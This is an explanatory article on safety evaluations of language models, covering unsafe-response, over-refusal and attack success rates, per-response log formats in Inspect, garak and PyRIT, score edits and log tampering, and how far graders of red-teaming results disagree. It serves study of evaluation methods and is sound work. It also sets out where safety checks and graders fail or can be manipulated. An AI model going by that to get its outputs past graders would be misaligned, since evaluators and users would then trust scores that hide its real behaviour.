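# Prompt-Level Logs and Scores in Language Model Safety Evaluations

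## What a safety evaluation produces

A safety evaluation tests how a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, behaves when people ask it for something harmful or bring up a sensitive subject. The evaluator sends the model a set of test prompts, often thousands, judges every reply, and summarises the judgments in one or a few numbers. AI companies publish these numbers in the system card, a long document released with a new model. Independent organisations also run tests and publish their results. Each number is calculated from a file with an entry for every reply. This file contains nearly everything the evaluator learned, but few people outside the organisation that ran the test see it.

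### From prompts to a percentage

One example is AILuminate, a public safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, testers enter prompts and record the responses, specialised evaluator models mark the responses that violate a written standard, and the findings are summarised in a report.

A safety evaluation starts with choosing the prompts. An *item* is a test prompt together with its identifier, its category and, if it has one, its expected answer. AILuminate sorts its items into twelve hazard categories, including defamation, hate, suicide and indiscriminate weapons. According to MLCommons, the test has more than 24,000 items per language, with 12,000 public ones for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. MLCommons wrote the items for the test rather than taking them from the conversations of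 real malicious or vulnerable users.

Next, software called the *harness* sends the items to the model and collects its responses. A *response* is what the model returns to one item on one attempt. Most models generate text partly at random, so a *repeat*, a second attempt at the same item with the same settings, can produce a different response. AILuminate stops after a single exchange. Other tests run whole conversations or have the model act as an agent that uses tools over many steps. The output to be judged is then a *transcript*, the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results.

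A *grader* then scores each response. It may be a person, a rule that searches for phrases of refusal, a trained classifier or another language model, and it usually works from a *rubric*, a set of written criteria. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents a grader as a function that takes a prompt and its response and returns 0 or 1. The grader needs the prompt because "Yes, twice a day is fine" is harmless as an answer about brushing teeth but could be lethal as an answer about a medicine. Two graders can disagree about the same response, sometimes badly.

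For each response, the harness stores a *record* of the input, output, settings, score and reason for the score. All the records from one run make up the *log*.

Last, the evaluator averages. Write $s_i = 1$ if the grader marked the response to item $i$ as unsafe and $s_i = 0$ if not. With one response to each of $N$ items, the mean is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i ,$$

which is simply the number of unsafe responses divided by the number of items. Any number that somebody computes over many records in this way is a *summary score*. MLCommons goes one step further and turns the percentage into one of five grades, mostly by comparison with a reference built from two small, freely available models. "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violations as the reference, "Very Good" means fewer than half as many, and "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1%. In the first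 results four systems, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small open model Gemma 2 9B, earned the same "Very Good". So thousands of scores can end up as two words.

The records exist at this point whether or not anyone publishes them. Evaluators routinely discard them after computing the averages, according to the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026).

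### The usual summary scores

The mean above, computed over harmful prompts, is the **unsafe-response rate**. Companies often report its complement, so that higher is better. Anthropic reports a harmless response rate, the share of prompts on which the response did not facilitate the requested harm. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives a rate of 94.67% without a system prompt, which means an unsafe-response rate of about 5.3%. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar measure, the safe completion rate, which counts responses and actions that the company's safety policies do not forbid.

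The **refusal rate** is the share of responses in which the model declines to help. Whether a high rate is good depends on the prompts. Refusing a request for a bomb recipe is correct, but refusing a question about the history of explosives is a mistake, called an over-refusal. Companies test for over-refusal separately because a model that refused everything would never give an unsafe response but would be useless. Anthropic tested the same Claude model on benign prompts from the same 16 policy areas and in the same seven languages as the harmful ones, and found an over-refusal rate of 0% without a system prompt and 0.34% in its consumer app.

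Whether a response is a refusal and whether it is safe are separate questions. A model can answer a worrying question safely, and OpenAI's measure gives credit for that. A model can also refuse and then give away something it shouldn't, and a grader that only looks for words of refusal will pass the response.

The **attack success rate** belongs to tests in which the evaluator actively tries to get round the model's safeguards, for instance with a *jailbreak*, a prompt built for that purpose. Chouldechova and colleagues define it as the fraction of attacks judged successful in drawing out undesirable behaviour. That sounds like another plain mean, but there is a catch in what counts as one attack. Evaluators often allow several attempts at each harmful request. A common version of the score, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it out, counts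 a request as a success if any one of up to $K$ responses passes the grader:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one response to request } i \text{ is a success}\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests, and the bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The result is a share of requests, which can differ greatly from the share of responses. Suppose an evaluator tries ten requests five times each and gets one harmful response to each request. Ten of the fifty responses (20%) are harmful, but all ten requests (100%) succeeded. Either figure could appear in a paper as the attack success rate. OpenAI uses the stricter convention in its tests with attackers that adapt over several turns, where the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of the attacker's attempts.

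None of these scores estimates how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, and the companies warn against reading them that way. OpenAI built its main set of test conversations around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it notes that error rates on this set do not represent average traffic.

### Two models that both score 20%

A hypothetical test has ten items in five categories. The harness sends each item once to Model A and once to Model B, and the grader marks each unsafe response with a 1. The essential parts of the two logs look like this.

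| Item | Category | What the prompt asks for | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | Insults | A rude nickname for a colleague | 1 | 0 |
| 02 | Insults | A verse mocking a neighbour's cooking | 1 | 0 |
| 03 | Weapons | Help with making an explosive | 0 | 1 |
| 04 | Weapons | Help with making a toxic gas | 0 | 1 |
| 05 | Fraud | A forged invoice | 0 | 0 |
| 06 | Fraud | A letter that poses as a bank's | 0 | 0 |
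| 07 | Privacy | A stranger's home address | 0 | 0 |
| 08 | Privacy | A private person's medical history | 0 | 0 |
| 09 | Self-harm | Encouragement to stop eating | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Self-harm | Praise for self-injury | 0 | 0 |

And this is the summary.

| | Unsafe responses | Unsafe-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Model B | 2 of 10 | 20% |

If Model A and Model B each fail two of ten prompts, both have a failure rate of 20%. But if Model A's failures are rude replies written on request and Model B's are instructions for making weapons, hardly anyone would call the two models equally safe. The rate depends only on how many prompts a model fails, not on which ones. There are 45 ways to place two failures among ten prompts, and all of them give 20%. A reader who has only the rate therefore cannot reconstruct the log it was computed from.

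An obvious fix is to give the grave items more weight. If each weapons item counts five times and every other item once, the total weight is 18, Model A scores 2/18 (11%), and Model B scores 10/18 (56%). That is better, but the factor of five is a choice, and a reader who doubts it needs the individual scores to try another number. The plain mean also involves a choice of weights. It weights all items equally, so in this example an item about a rude nickname counts as much as one about a toxic gas.

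### The headline, the breakdown and the record

An evaluator can report results like these at three levels of detail. The least detailed is the headline number, here 20%. A breakdown by category gives a rate for each kind of item, which is enough to distinguish the models here because Model A fails on both insults and Model B fails on both weapons requests. The individual records give each prompt, the response and the reason for the score. A reader would need these records to find out whether Model B produced working instructions for a toxic gas or a paragraph of school chemistry that an overcautious grader flagged.

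The 94.67% in Anthropic's system card is a real example of a result reported at all three levels, though briefly. The new model scored lower overall than Claude Opus 5, the company's previous release, which scored 96.34%. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to a single domain, illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. A reader with only the two overall scores would probably suppose that the new model was a little less careful in every domain. The system card also describes one response, in which the model declined to name a dose for an injection but gave specific details of how to make injecting safer. According to Anthropic, many of the flagged responses actively discouraged drug use but failed because of the procedural detail they contained, since the company deliberately grades this test conservatively.

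Public health workers and company lawyers might disagree about whether safer-injection advice is a safety failure. They could debate this sensibly if they could read the response, but they could not tell from the 94.67% figure that there was anything to debate. However, Anthropic chose the example and described it in its own words, and a single response is weak evidence of what the other failures look like.

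MLCommons publishes the first two levels for AILuminate as an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. OpenAI also reports its safe completion rates by category. But a breakdown can still hide differences between models if its categories are too broad. If the ten-item test had put insults and weapons requests in a single "hostility" category, the two models would have looked identical again.

### Where the demand for item-level results comes from

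The modern case for publishing the third level took shape in April 2023, when sixteen researchers published *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* in *Science* (Burnell, Schellaert et al., 2023). The paper covers AI systems of every kind, with particular attention to medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. It argues that aggregate scores make it hard to predict how a system will perform in a specific situation, and that the results for individual test cases, which would let other people break down the aggregates, were rarely available.

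The article's best-known illustration was a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A breakdown from a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that it misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. The article pointed out that the same program would have a much higher accuracy if it were tested only on light-skinned faces. Another example was BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, whose overall score weighted a task about sports the same as one about causal reasoning. The article also described an AI system for breast cancer screening that did better overall than six radiologists but missed cancers that all six had caught.

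Some of the same people had published an earlier version of this idea in *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022). They went back over the results of the Animal-AI competition and pointed out that agents with the same average performance can succeed and fail on very different tasks, like Model A and Model B.

For its second complaint, the *Science* article cited an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. The article called the analysis recent, but the source is a 2018 paper, so the figure was already five years old. The figure also covers AI research in general rather than safety testing. Burnell and colleagues' explanation is less dated. Researchers get little reward for cleaning, documenting and maintaining results, and many feared that others would use the data to find flaws in their systems or beat them to the next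 publication.

The article ended with four guidelines. The first is that evaluators should break performance down by any feature of the test cases that is known or suspected to matter, and explain how they aggregated results. The second is that designers of benchmarks (standard tests that many systems take) should vary those features systematically and label every case with them. The last two call for the release of all recorded results for each system on each test case, and of information about the cases, including their labels. To encourage compliance, the article suggested that journals change their reporting rules, that funding agencies make release a condition of funding, and that each set of results carry an identifier so that its creators get credit when others use it.

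The researchers conceded that labelling test cases is laborious and that slicing results into small groups can produce patterns that are accidents of the data. To address the second problem, they proposed using large and varied sets of cases, correcting for multiple comparisons and choosing features in advance where possible. They accepted that privacy or practical constraints would sometimes prevent the release of case-by-case results, but thought most could be published. As proof that this was feasible, they pointed to HELM, a benchmark for language models whose developers had already made such results available.

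Other groups have since built shared formats and archives for such data. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common record format. OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses, accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*.

Most safety scores still appear as a single line, such as "Model B: 20% unsafe". Readers can't tell from this which prompts the model failed on, or whether it would fail on them every time or only once in fifty tries. They also can't tell who or what judged the responses unsafe, or whether a second grader would have agreed. The score also doesn't show whether the test itself worked, with sound items, complete responses and no *contamination*, meaning that neither the items nor their answers were in the model's training data.

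## What the record of a single response contains

In the ten-item test above, the grader marked Model B's response to item 04, a request for help making a toxic gas, as unsafe. People can check that mark only if the harness recorded the information they need. One harness with a thoroughly documented format is Inspect, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

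### One record from an Inspect log

Here is an invented record for item 04. The fields come from *inspect_ai.log*, UK AISI's reference page for the Inspect log format, where a record is a "sample" and a repeat is an "epoch". Inspect stores the information in the last two rows once for the whole run.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Item identifier | 04 |
| Repeat number | 1 |
| Input | "How do I make a toxic gas at home?" |
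| Target | Declines and gives no instructions |
| Messages | The input and the output, with no system prompt |
| Output | "I can't help with making one. If you're studying the subject, chlorine was used as a weapon in the First World War. It damages the lungs, and armies soon issued gas masks." |
| Reason the output ended | Model finished |
| Score | 1 (unsafe) |
| Explanation of the score | "Names a toxic gas and describes its effects on the body." |
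| Error | None |
| Token use | 10 in, 39 out |
| Time taken | 2.1 seconds |
| Model and settings | Model B, version of 14 September 2026; temperature 1.0; at most 500 tokens |
| Grader | A language model with version 3 of the rubric |

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The real format has more than thirty fields per sample, but many stay empty in a test with a single exchange.

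Anyone who reads the output can see that the score is doubtful, because Model B declined the request and added only information found in any school history book.

The identifier and the repeat number show which response this is. Without an identifier, a reader can't be sure that two runs used the same items. Batzner and colleagues re-ran fourteen HELM tests on three older models and compared the scores with HELM's published ones, response by response. They couldn't do this for one test, Entity-Matching, because a change in the order of the rows had led the two runs to draw different examples from the same dataset. Their format includes a hash of each item, a short fingerprint computed from its text and expected answer, and no hash from one run matched any from the other.

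The input is the item's own text, and the messages are the whole conversation, including any system prompt the harness added. Without the exact input, nobody can tell what the model was responding to or send it the same thing again. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the guide to Inspect's log format, Inspect by default saves the raw request to the model's provider only for the first few calls and for calls that fail. For the rest, a reader has to rely on the harness's record of the conversation, unless the evaluator switched on full logging.

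The target is the expected answer, which would be a number in a mathematics test but may be a description of acceptable behaviour in a safety test, as it is here.

The output is the most damaging part of the record to lose. If only the score were kept, item 04 would be recorded as a weapons failure and nobody could dispute it. Keeping the output lets a second grader judge the same response, and lets an evaluator who changes the rubric regrade old responses without running the model again.

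Besides its value, an Inspect score can include the answer the grader extracted from the output and an explanation. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* urges people who write their own graders to fill in all of these. A grader that returns only "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't record what it compared, and some graders make basic mistakes, such as treating "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers.

In a safety test, the grader's explanation is of limited use without the rubric. The grader flagged item 04 because the response names a toxic gas and describes its effects. If the rubric forbids any such description, the grader applied it correctly and the rubric is too strict. If the rubric forbids only instructions, the grader made a mistake. A reader who has neither the rubric nor the grader's prompt can't tell whether to correct one score or rewrite the test. Inspect records the grader's settings for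 the run, and a language-model grader can save its full grading transcript with each score.

Error status can change an evaluation's result. Suppose an evaluator sends 100 items, the connection fails on 50, and 10 of the 50 responses that arrive are unsafe. The unsafe-response rate is 10/50, or 20%. A harness that counts the failed calls as safe responses will report 10/100, or 10%. Inspect has separate fields for an error that stopped an attempt, for earlier errors that led to a retry, and for a time or token limit that cut the attempt short. A grader that can't determine a score can leave a response unscored, and Inspect then excludes that response from averages.

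Batzner and colleagues found such a case in HELM's published results for Pythia, an older open model, where the responses to one reasoning test were empty and scored zero. When the researchers ran the model themselves, it produced text and scored low, but above zero. They attribute the empty responses to the software that served the model. Empty responses make a model look incapable in a reasoning test, but in a safety test they would look like good behaviour because they contain nothing harmful.

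Token use can help identify responses that were cut off. If the output is exactly as long as the limit allows, the model probably hadn't finished, and the grader may have passed a response that would have become harmful if it had continued.

Finally, a reader needs the exact model version. Without it, nobody can tell whether a score changed between March and June because of a new model or a new test. The name an evaluator requests may be only an alias. Batzner and colleagues give the example of a log in which the evaluator requested "gpt-4o-mini" and the response metadata identified the version dated 18 July 2024. Inspect stores the requested name, the generation settings, the versions of the software packages, and the exact revision of the test's code, with a flag for unsaved changes. It also notes in the individual record if a different model answered instead. But most of the settings are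 stored once for the whole run, so a record copied out of its log doesn't include them.

### What other safety tools keep

Inspect is a general harness. Other tools, such as Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, specialise in simulated attacks. The table compares Inspect's records with theirs, as described in garak's *attempt* and Microsoft's *memory data types*.

| | Inspect | garak | PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
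| One entry covers | One attempt at one item | One prompt and all the responses to it | One piece of one message |
| Input | Item text and full conversation | Prompt and full conversation | Prompt before and after any automatic change |
| Judgment | Value, explanation, edit history | A score for each response from each detector | Value, rationale, identity of the grader |
| Progress or failure | Error, retries, limit reached | Unsent, answered, or answered and graded | Error status, such as "blocked" |

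The tools record different things because they have different purposes. PyRIT can transform a prompt before sending it, so it has to store both the original and the transformed version. An evaluator who kept only the original would judge the model's refusal or answer against text the model never received. PyRIT also records which grader produced each score. It identifies graders and other components by a hash of their configuration, so any change to the settings produces a new identifier.

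A garak "detector" is a grader, and several detectors can score the same set of responses. garak's *reading the results* shows that 20 of 20 outputs from GPT-2, an older model, passed one keyword detector, while 17 of the same 20 passed another, which garak displays as a 15% failure rate. The entry for each prompt has room for free-form notes but no dedicated place for a detector's reasons. This matters little for a keyword detector, because anyone can run the word list over the output again, but it would matter more if the grader were a language model.

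According to garak's *Reporting*, each scan produces a full report with every attempt, a web page with the scores, and a "hit log" that lists only the successful attacks. The hit log is the quickest way to see how a model fails, but it can't give a success rate, because three hits could come from twenty attempts or from two thousand. When garak's developers added confidence intervals, they also supplied a tool that computes them from the full reports of earlier scans.

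The attack tool garak keeps a separate count of responses that a detector couldn't score and leaves them out of the total. According to Microsoft's documentation, the code of PyRIT, the other attack tool, distinguishes a blocked response from an empty one and from an unknown error. PyRIT can also label a whole attack "undetermined" when it can't tell whether the attack met its objective. DefectDojo, a program for tracking security flaws that imports PyRIT's results, marks those conversations for a person to read. It lists errors such as rate limits and timeouts separately, because they are not refusals and provide no evidence about the model. It doesn't import attacks that the model refused, so its records, like the hit log, can't be used to calculate a success rate.

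In a late 2024 version of modelbench, MLCommons' software for its safety benchmarks, a finished run produced web pages with the scores. The run also kept the raw requests, responses and annotations, but the web pages did not show them. The evaluator had to export them as spreadsheet files with a separate command.

### Three depths, and how much space they take

An Inspect log can run to several gigabytes, so UK AISI provides three ways to read one.

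The shallowest level is the header, which contains the model, the settings, the status of the run and the aggregate scores, but not the individual samples. For the ten-item test, Model B's header would show 20% and details of how the evaluator reached that score. In Inspect's own file format, the header can also include each item's score, averaged over repeats. A reader could then see that Model B failed items 03 and 04, but not the text of those items.

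The next level of detail is the sample summaries, one per response. Each contains the input, the target, the score and any error. It omits the output, the conversation and any images, and cuts long text in the metadata to about a thousand characters. UK AISI's guide and its reference page differ on whether the summary includes the explanation of the score. From these summaries, a reader can find out which prompts failed, but not whether the grader was right about item 04, because the response is missing.

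Only the full samples contain everything. UK AISI recommends using the summaries to find the samples of interest, such as all those with errors, and opening only those. Reading the summaries is orders of magnitude faster than reading every full sample. A companion tool, Inspect Scout, analyses the stored transcripts automatically.

Inspect's compressed log format typically takes an eighth of the space of plain text and lets the log viewer open one sample without loading the rest. The viewer can become slow with plain text files over 50 megabytes.

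Agent tasks used to be much worse. At every step, the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, and a simple log saves it again each time. If each step adds one message, a task of $N$ steps stores

$$1 + 2 + \dots + N = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

messages, which is 5,050 for a task of 100 steps. Newer versions of Inspect store each repeated message once and use better compression. UK AISI reports that logs of typical agent tests, such as the software-repair test SWE-bench, shrank by a factor of ten, and logs of longer tasks by more.

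Records from a test with single exchanges take up little space. At a generous 5 kilobytes per record, the 12,000 private items of AILuminate would fill about 60 megabytes, so an evaluator would save very little storage by discarding them.

### Correcting a score after the run

Suppose a reviewer named Alice reads item 04 and decides that the response is safe. Overwriting the 1 with a 0 would hide the change, so Inspect has an editing function that records it. Alice supplies the new value and her name, and can add a reason, such as "historical facts only, no instructions". Inspect keeps the original score in a history attached to the record, adds the time of the edit, and logs the edit as an event in the sample. It then recomputes the summary scores, and Model B's unsafe-response rate falls from 2/10 to 1/10.

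The change exists only in the computer's memory until Alice writes the log back to disk. She can save the edited log as a separate copy, which leaves the original file unchanged.

Some responses should not be scored, for instance because the test environment broke. An evaluator can mark these as invalid, recording a name, a time and an optional reason. If the run belongs to a larger set of evaluations, Inspect will retry it the next time the set runs.

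The edit history is useful even to a reader who trusts every correction. Reviewers tend to recheck responses marked unsafe. If they recheck all of those and none of the responses marked safe, every edit will change a 1 to a 0, and the failure rate can only fall. The final rate may then be too low even if each edit is right. A reader would see this one-sided pattern in the edit history but could not detect it from the corrected rate alone.

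### Who controls the file

The edit history is reliable only if people make their changes through the editing function. UK AISI's guide to Inspect warns, "Whoever wrote a log controls every field in it." The warning concerns computer security, because retrying or rescoring a log can run code that the log names, and a stranger's log could name malicious code. It applies equally to logs used as evidence, since the edit history is itself a set of fields in the file. Someone with access to the file could change a score and its history together, delete an embarrassing record and adjust the totals, or run the test five times and keep the best log.

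A log that the evaluator holds is evidence only to the extent that others trust the evaluator to have kept it intact. This matters most when a company tests its own model, because it then controls the model, the test and the log.

PyRIT stores a hash of each prompt, according to Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.memory.memory_models*. If a file is damaged, the text and the hash will no longer match. But a forger could change the text and compute a new hash, so the original hash can expose a deliberate change only if someone else received a copy of it beforehand. An evaluator could publish a hash of the entire log on the day of the run without revealing any prompts. Even then, the hash would not show whether the evaluator had left other runs unreported.

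A log can also be checked against the model provider's own records. Inspect saves the IDs that several providers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, assign to requests and responses, so a provider could look up a disputed request and confirm that it took place. This is a decent safeguard unless the tester and the provider are the same organisation, in which case it adds almost nothing and the remaining option is for an outsider to hold a copy of the log.

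### A common format: Every Eval Ever

An outsider who collects logs from many evaluators soon finds that they don't fit together. Every Eval Ever, which Batzner and colleagues presented in June 2026, combines a shared format with a public archive. Each entry describes one evaluation run in five blocks:

- where the result comes from, including whether the model's developer or an independent party ran the test
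- which model it was, and through which service or software the evaluator reached it
- the generation settings
- the scores and what they mean, including whether a low score is good or bad
- the data for individual responses, in an optional companion file

The note on direction is needed to interpret a score because it records whether higher or lower is better. As the researchers point out, 0.31 is a good result on a measure of toxicity and a poor one on a test of programming.

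To save evaluators from retyping their logs by hand, the project offers converters for three widely used harnesses: HELM, Inspect, and lm-evaluation-harness, from the nonprofit EleutherAI. The converters can carry over data on individual responses if the original log contains it.

The paper's standard example of why the context matters is LLaMA 65B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The model, which Meta released in 2023, scored 63.7 under HELM and 48.8 under lm-evaluation-harness. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a blog post from Hugging Face, which hosted the leaderboard with the lower number, examines the code to explain the gap. The prompts differed slightly; for example, only HELM's began with a line naming the subject. The scoring also differed. HELM had the model write an answer and checked whether it was the right letter, so an irrelevant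 word earned no points. The other harness compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each of the four options and took the most likely one as its answer.

The choice of harness even reversed a ranking. Falcon 40B scored below LLaMA 65B under HELM (57.1 to 63.7) but above it under lm-evaluation-harness (52.7 to 48.8). The lm-evaluation-harness developers later changed their scoring to match MMLU's original code, under which LLaMA 65B had scored 63.6.

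Two programs can produce scores 15 points apart on MMLU, even though it has an answer key. The gap could probably be larger on a safety test where a grader has to decide what counts as harmful. Every Eval Ever accepts both LLaMA results as valid and labels each with its harness. Readers can tell from the labels that they shouldn't compare the scores directly, but to explain the gap they also need the exact inputs and the scoring method, which Hugging Face had to find in the code.

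The archive also deals with part of the custody problem by protecting records after they arrive. Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody may alter it. A correction is a new record with a link to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a flag and a reason. The entry for a run can include a checksum for the companion file and the number of rows in it, so a reader could detect a later deletion. The automatic checks on submission look for problems such as missing fields and duplicates, but they can't establish whether the evaluator ran the test honestly.

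By 4 May 2026 the archive held more than 200,000 aggregate results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in 31 source formats. The researchers estimate that repeating all these evaluations with a mid-priced or expensive model and a second model as grader would cost between $220,000 and $370,000. The estimate is rough because it assumes 1,000 short items per test.

But most of these results are summary scores. About 71% of the runs come from a single source, the research-paper website alphaXiv, and scores copied from papers seldom come with the responses behind them. (The OpenEval archive instead builds every entry around an item and the responses to it.) Many records also lack details of how the model was run. On average across the 31 formats, only 23% of entries include the temperature and 27% include the service that ran the model, but the service is missing or unknown in 98% of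 all results. The project deliberately accepts partial records because a stricter rule would have excluded most of the available data.

Conversion can introduce errors. When a response in an lm-evaluation-harness log has no numeric score, the converter enters a 0 and marks the response as incorrect. A missing score on a knowledge test then looks like a wrong answer, and on a safety test where 0 means safe, an analyst relying on the number would count an ungraded response as safe.

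## How a single response is graded

Model B refused item 04 but included some history, and the grader scored the response 1, for unsafe. Another grader might have recorded a refusal, a mild lapse, or a series of yes-or-no answers. The form of the score limits what readers can learn from the log.

### Kinds of score

A *binary* score is a 0 or a 1, as in the ten-item test. It is easy to collect and average, but it doesn't show how bad a failure was.

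A *categorical* score places each response in one of several classes, such as refusal, safe answer or harmful answer. It records the kind of behaviour, but a refusal that also reveals something harmful fits two classes. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a safety evaluation in several languages, avoids this problem by labelling every response separately for refusal and for unsafe compliance, so a response can receive both labels.

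An *ordinal* score puts the response on an ordered scale, such as safe (0), low (1), medium (2) and high (3). This records the degree of harm, but the steps may not be equal, so averages are hard to interpret. One response at level 3 and two at level 0 have the same mean as three responses at level 1, but few people would call those results equivalent.

With a *decomposed* score, the grader answers several questions separately. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had language models answer six yes/no questions about each response: whether it refuses, is safe, is helpful, explains itself, gives warnings and takes account of cultural cues in the prompt. The models also gave a one-line explanation for each answer.

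Here is how the four kinds might apply to Model B's response.

| Kind of score | Possible score for item 04 | What a reader can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Unsafe | Whether the model refused, and how bad the response was |
| Categorical | Refusal | Whether the refusal contained anything harmful |
| Ordinal, 0 to 3 | 1 (low) | What raised the score above 0 |
| Decomposed | Refused: yes. Gave usable instructions: no. Described a weapon's effects: yes | How much each answer should count |

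A decomposed score keeps the most information, but reducing it to a single number means combining answers that may not measure the same thing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a statistical audit of the HarmBench safety test, found that scores on the behaviours HarmBench adds up don't rise and fall together from model to model. The copyright items are the clearest case, because a model can pass them either by refusing to reproduce a protected text or by never having memorised it. The total therefore reflects both what a model is willing to do and what it has memorised.

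### Compliance and harm

Graders often confuse whether the model did what the user asked with whether the output could hurt anyone. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, call these instruction compliance and harmful consequence. In their example, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then produced a recipe for sauce. In another case, a model asked for fake news wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and noted that it was false. A grader that only looks for refusal phrases would count the headline as a successful attack.

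Common graders use different criteria. HarmBench's classifier checks whether the response is a clear instance of the requested behaviour. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, checks whether the text is unsafe. StrongReject, a rubric for a language-model grader, gives refusals a zero and scores other responses on how specific and convincing they are.

An evaluator testing whether a model's safeguards hold should probably grade compliance, because a model that answers a dangerous chemistry question incorrectly may answer it correctly after an upgrade. An evaluator estimating how much damage the current model could do needs to grade the consequence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated graders, graded compliance, and its human labellers could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would never run. Wan and colleagues used a mixed rule in which responses to grave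 requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, only had to contain steps toward the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work, while fake news had to be capable of causing harm. Both rules are reasonable, but the resulting success rates measure different things.

The consequences of a response are also harder to grade. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator who programs can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

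### Eight graders on the same responses

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on *red teaming*, the deliberate attempt to draw harmful output from a model, to see how researchers define harm. Sixty-six of the papers report an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the grading model, and 23 gave none (some papers fall into more than one group). In most of the papers, the working definition was therefore whatever came with a borrowed dataset, classifier or prompt. One such prompt is simply an instruction to rate harmfulness from 1 to 5.

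The researchers then ran eight graders from this literature on the same outputs. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the dataset that the papers reused most, and applied two attacks to two models, Llama-2-7B-chat (2023) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024), which gave 2,080 responses. The first author labelled the 1,040 responses to one of the attacks by hand, without seeing the graders' decisions, and counted 48 successes. Because of the models' age, the success rates are no guide to current systems, but this matters little in an experiment about graders.

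| Grader | Success rate, Llama-2 | Success rate, Llama-3 | Missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| List of refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1–5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
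| GPT-4o, binary, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 0–10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, binary, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with the human labels that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none beyond chance. Percent agreement would be misleading here because successes are rare. A grader that called every response safe would agree with the annotator 95% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. OpenAI Moderation, a general content filter, agreed less often than that, 92% of the time.

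Depending on the grader, success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and both extremes come from the same 520 Llama-3 responses. The eight graders still agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. They all rejected 918, including the plain refusals, and all accepted 10. The 112 they disagreed on included 39 of the 48 successes that the annotator had found.

A grader can match the annotator's total and still misgrade many responses. GPT-4o with the 1–5 scale flagged 48 responses, as many as the annotator, so both success rates are 4.6%. But 16 of its 48 were false alarms, and it missed 16 real successes.

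The 4.6% also depends on the *cutoff*, the lowest rating counted as a success. The researchers had counted ratings of 3 and above. When they counted only the maximum rating of 5, a convention in some of the papers, the rate fell to 1.3% and kappa fell from 0.65 to 0.31. Moving the cutoff on the 0–10 scale barely changed the rate (5.6% to 6.2%) because GPT-4o gave mostly 0s and 10s.

Two graders ranked the models in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-2 look more vulnerable than Llama-3 (4.4% to 1.9%), while OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look more vulnerable (7.7% to 3.5%). The human labels show little difference between the models. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the OpenAI gap is statistically significant. A paper that used just one of these graders could have named either model as safer, depending on which grader it used. Chouldechova and colleagues argue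 that many published conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on comparisons that are no sounder.

The individual records explain the reversal. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 successes, and 14 of those were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation raised 34 false alarms on Llama-3, 32 of them on refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. It scores the response without the request, so it can flag a refusal for mentioning a bomb. It also has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests.

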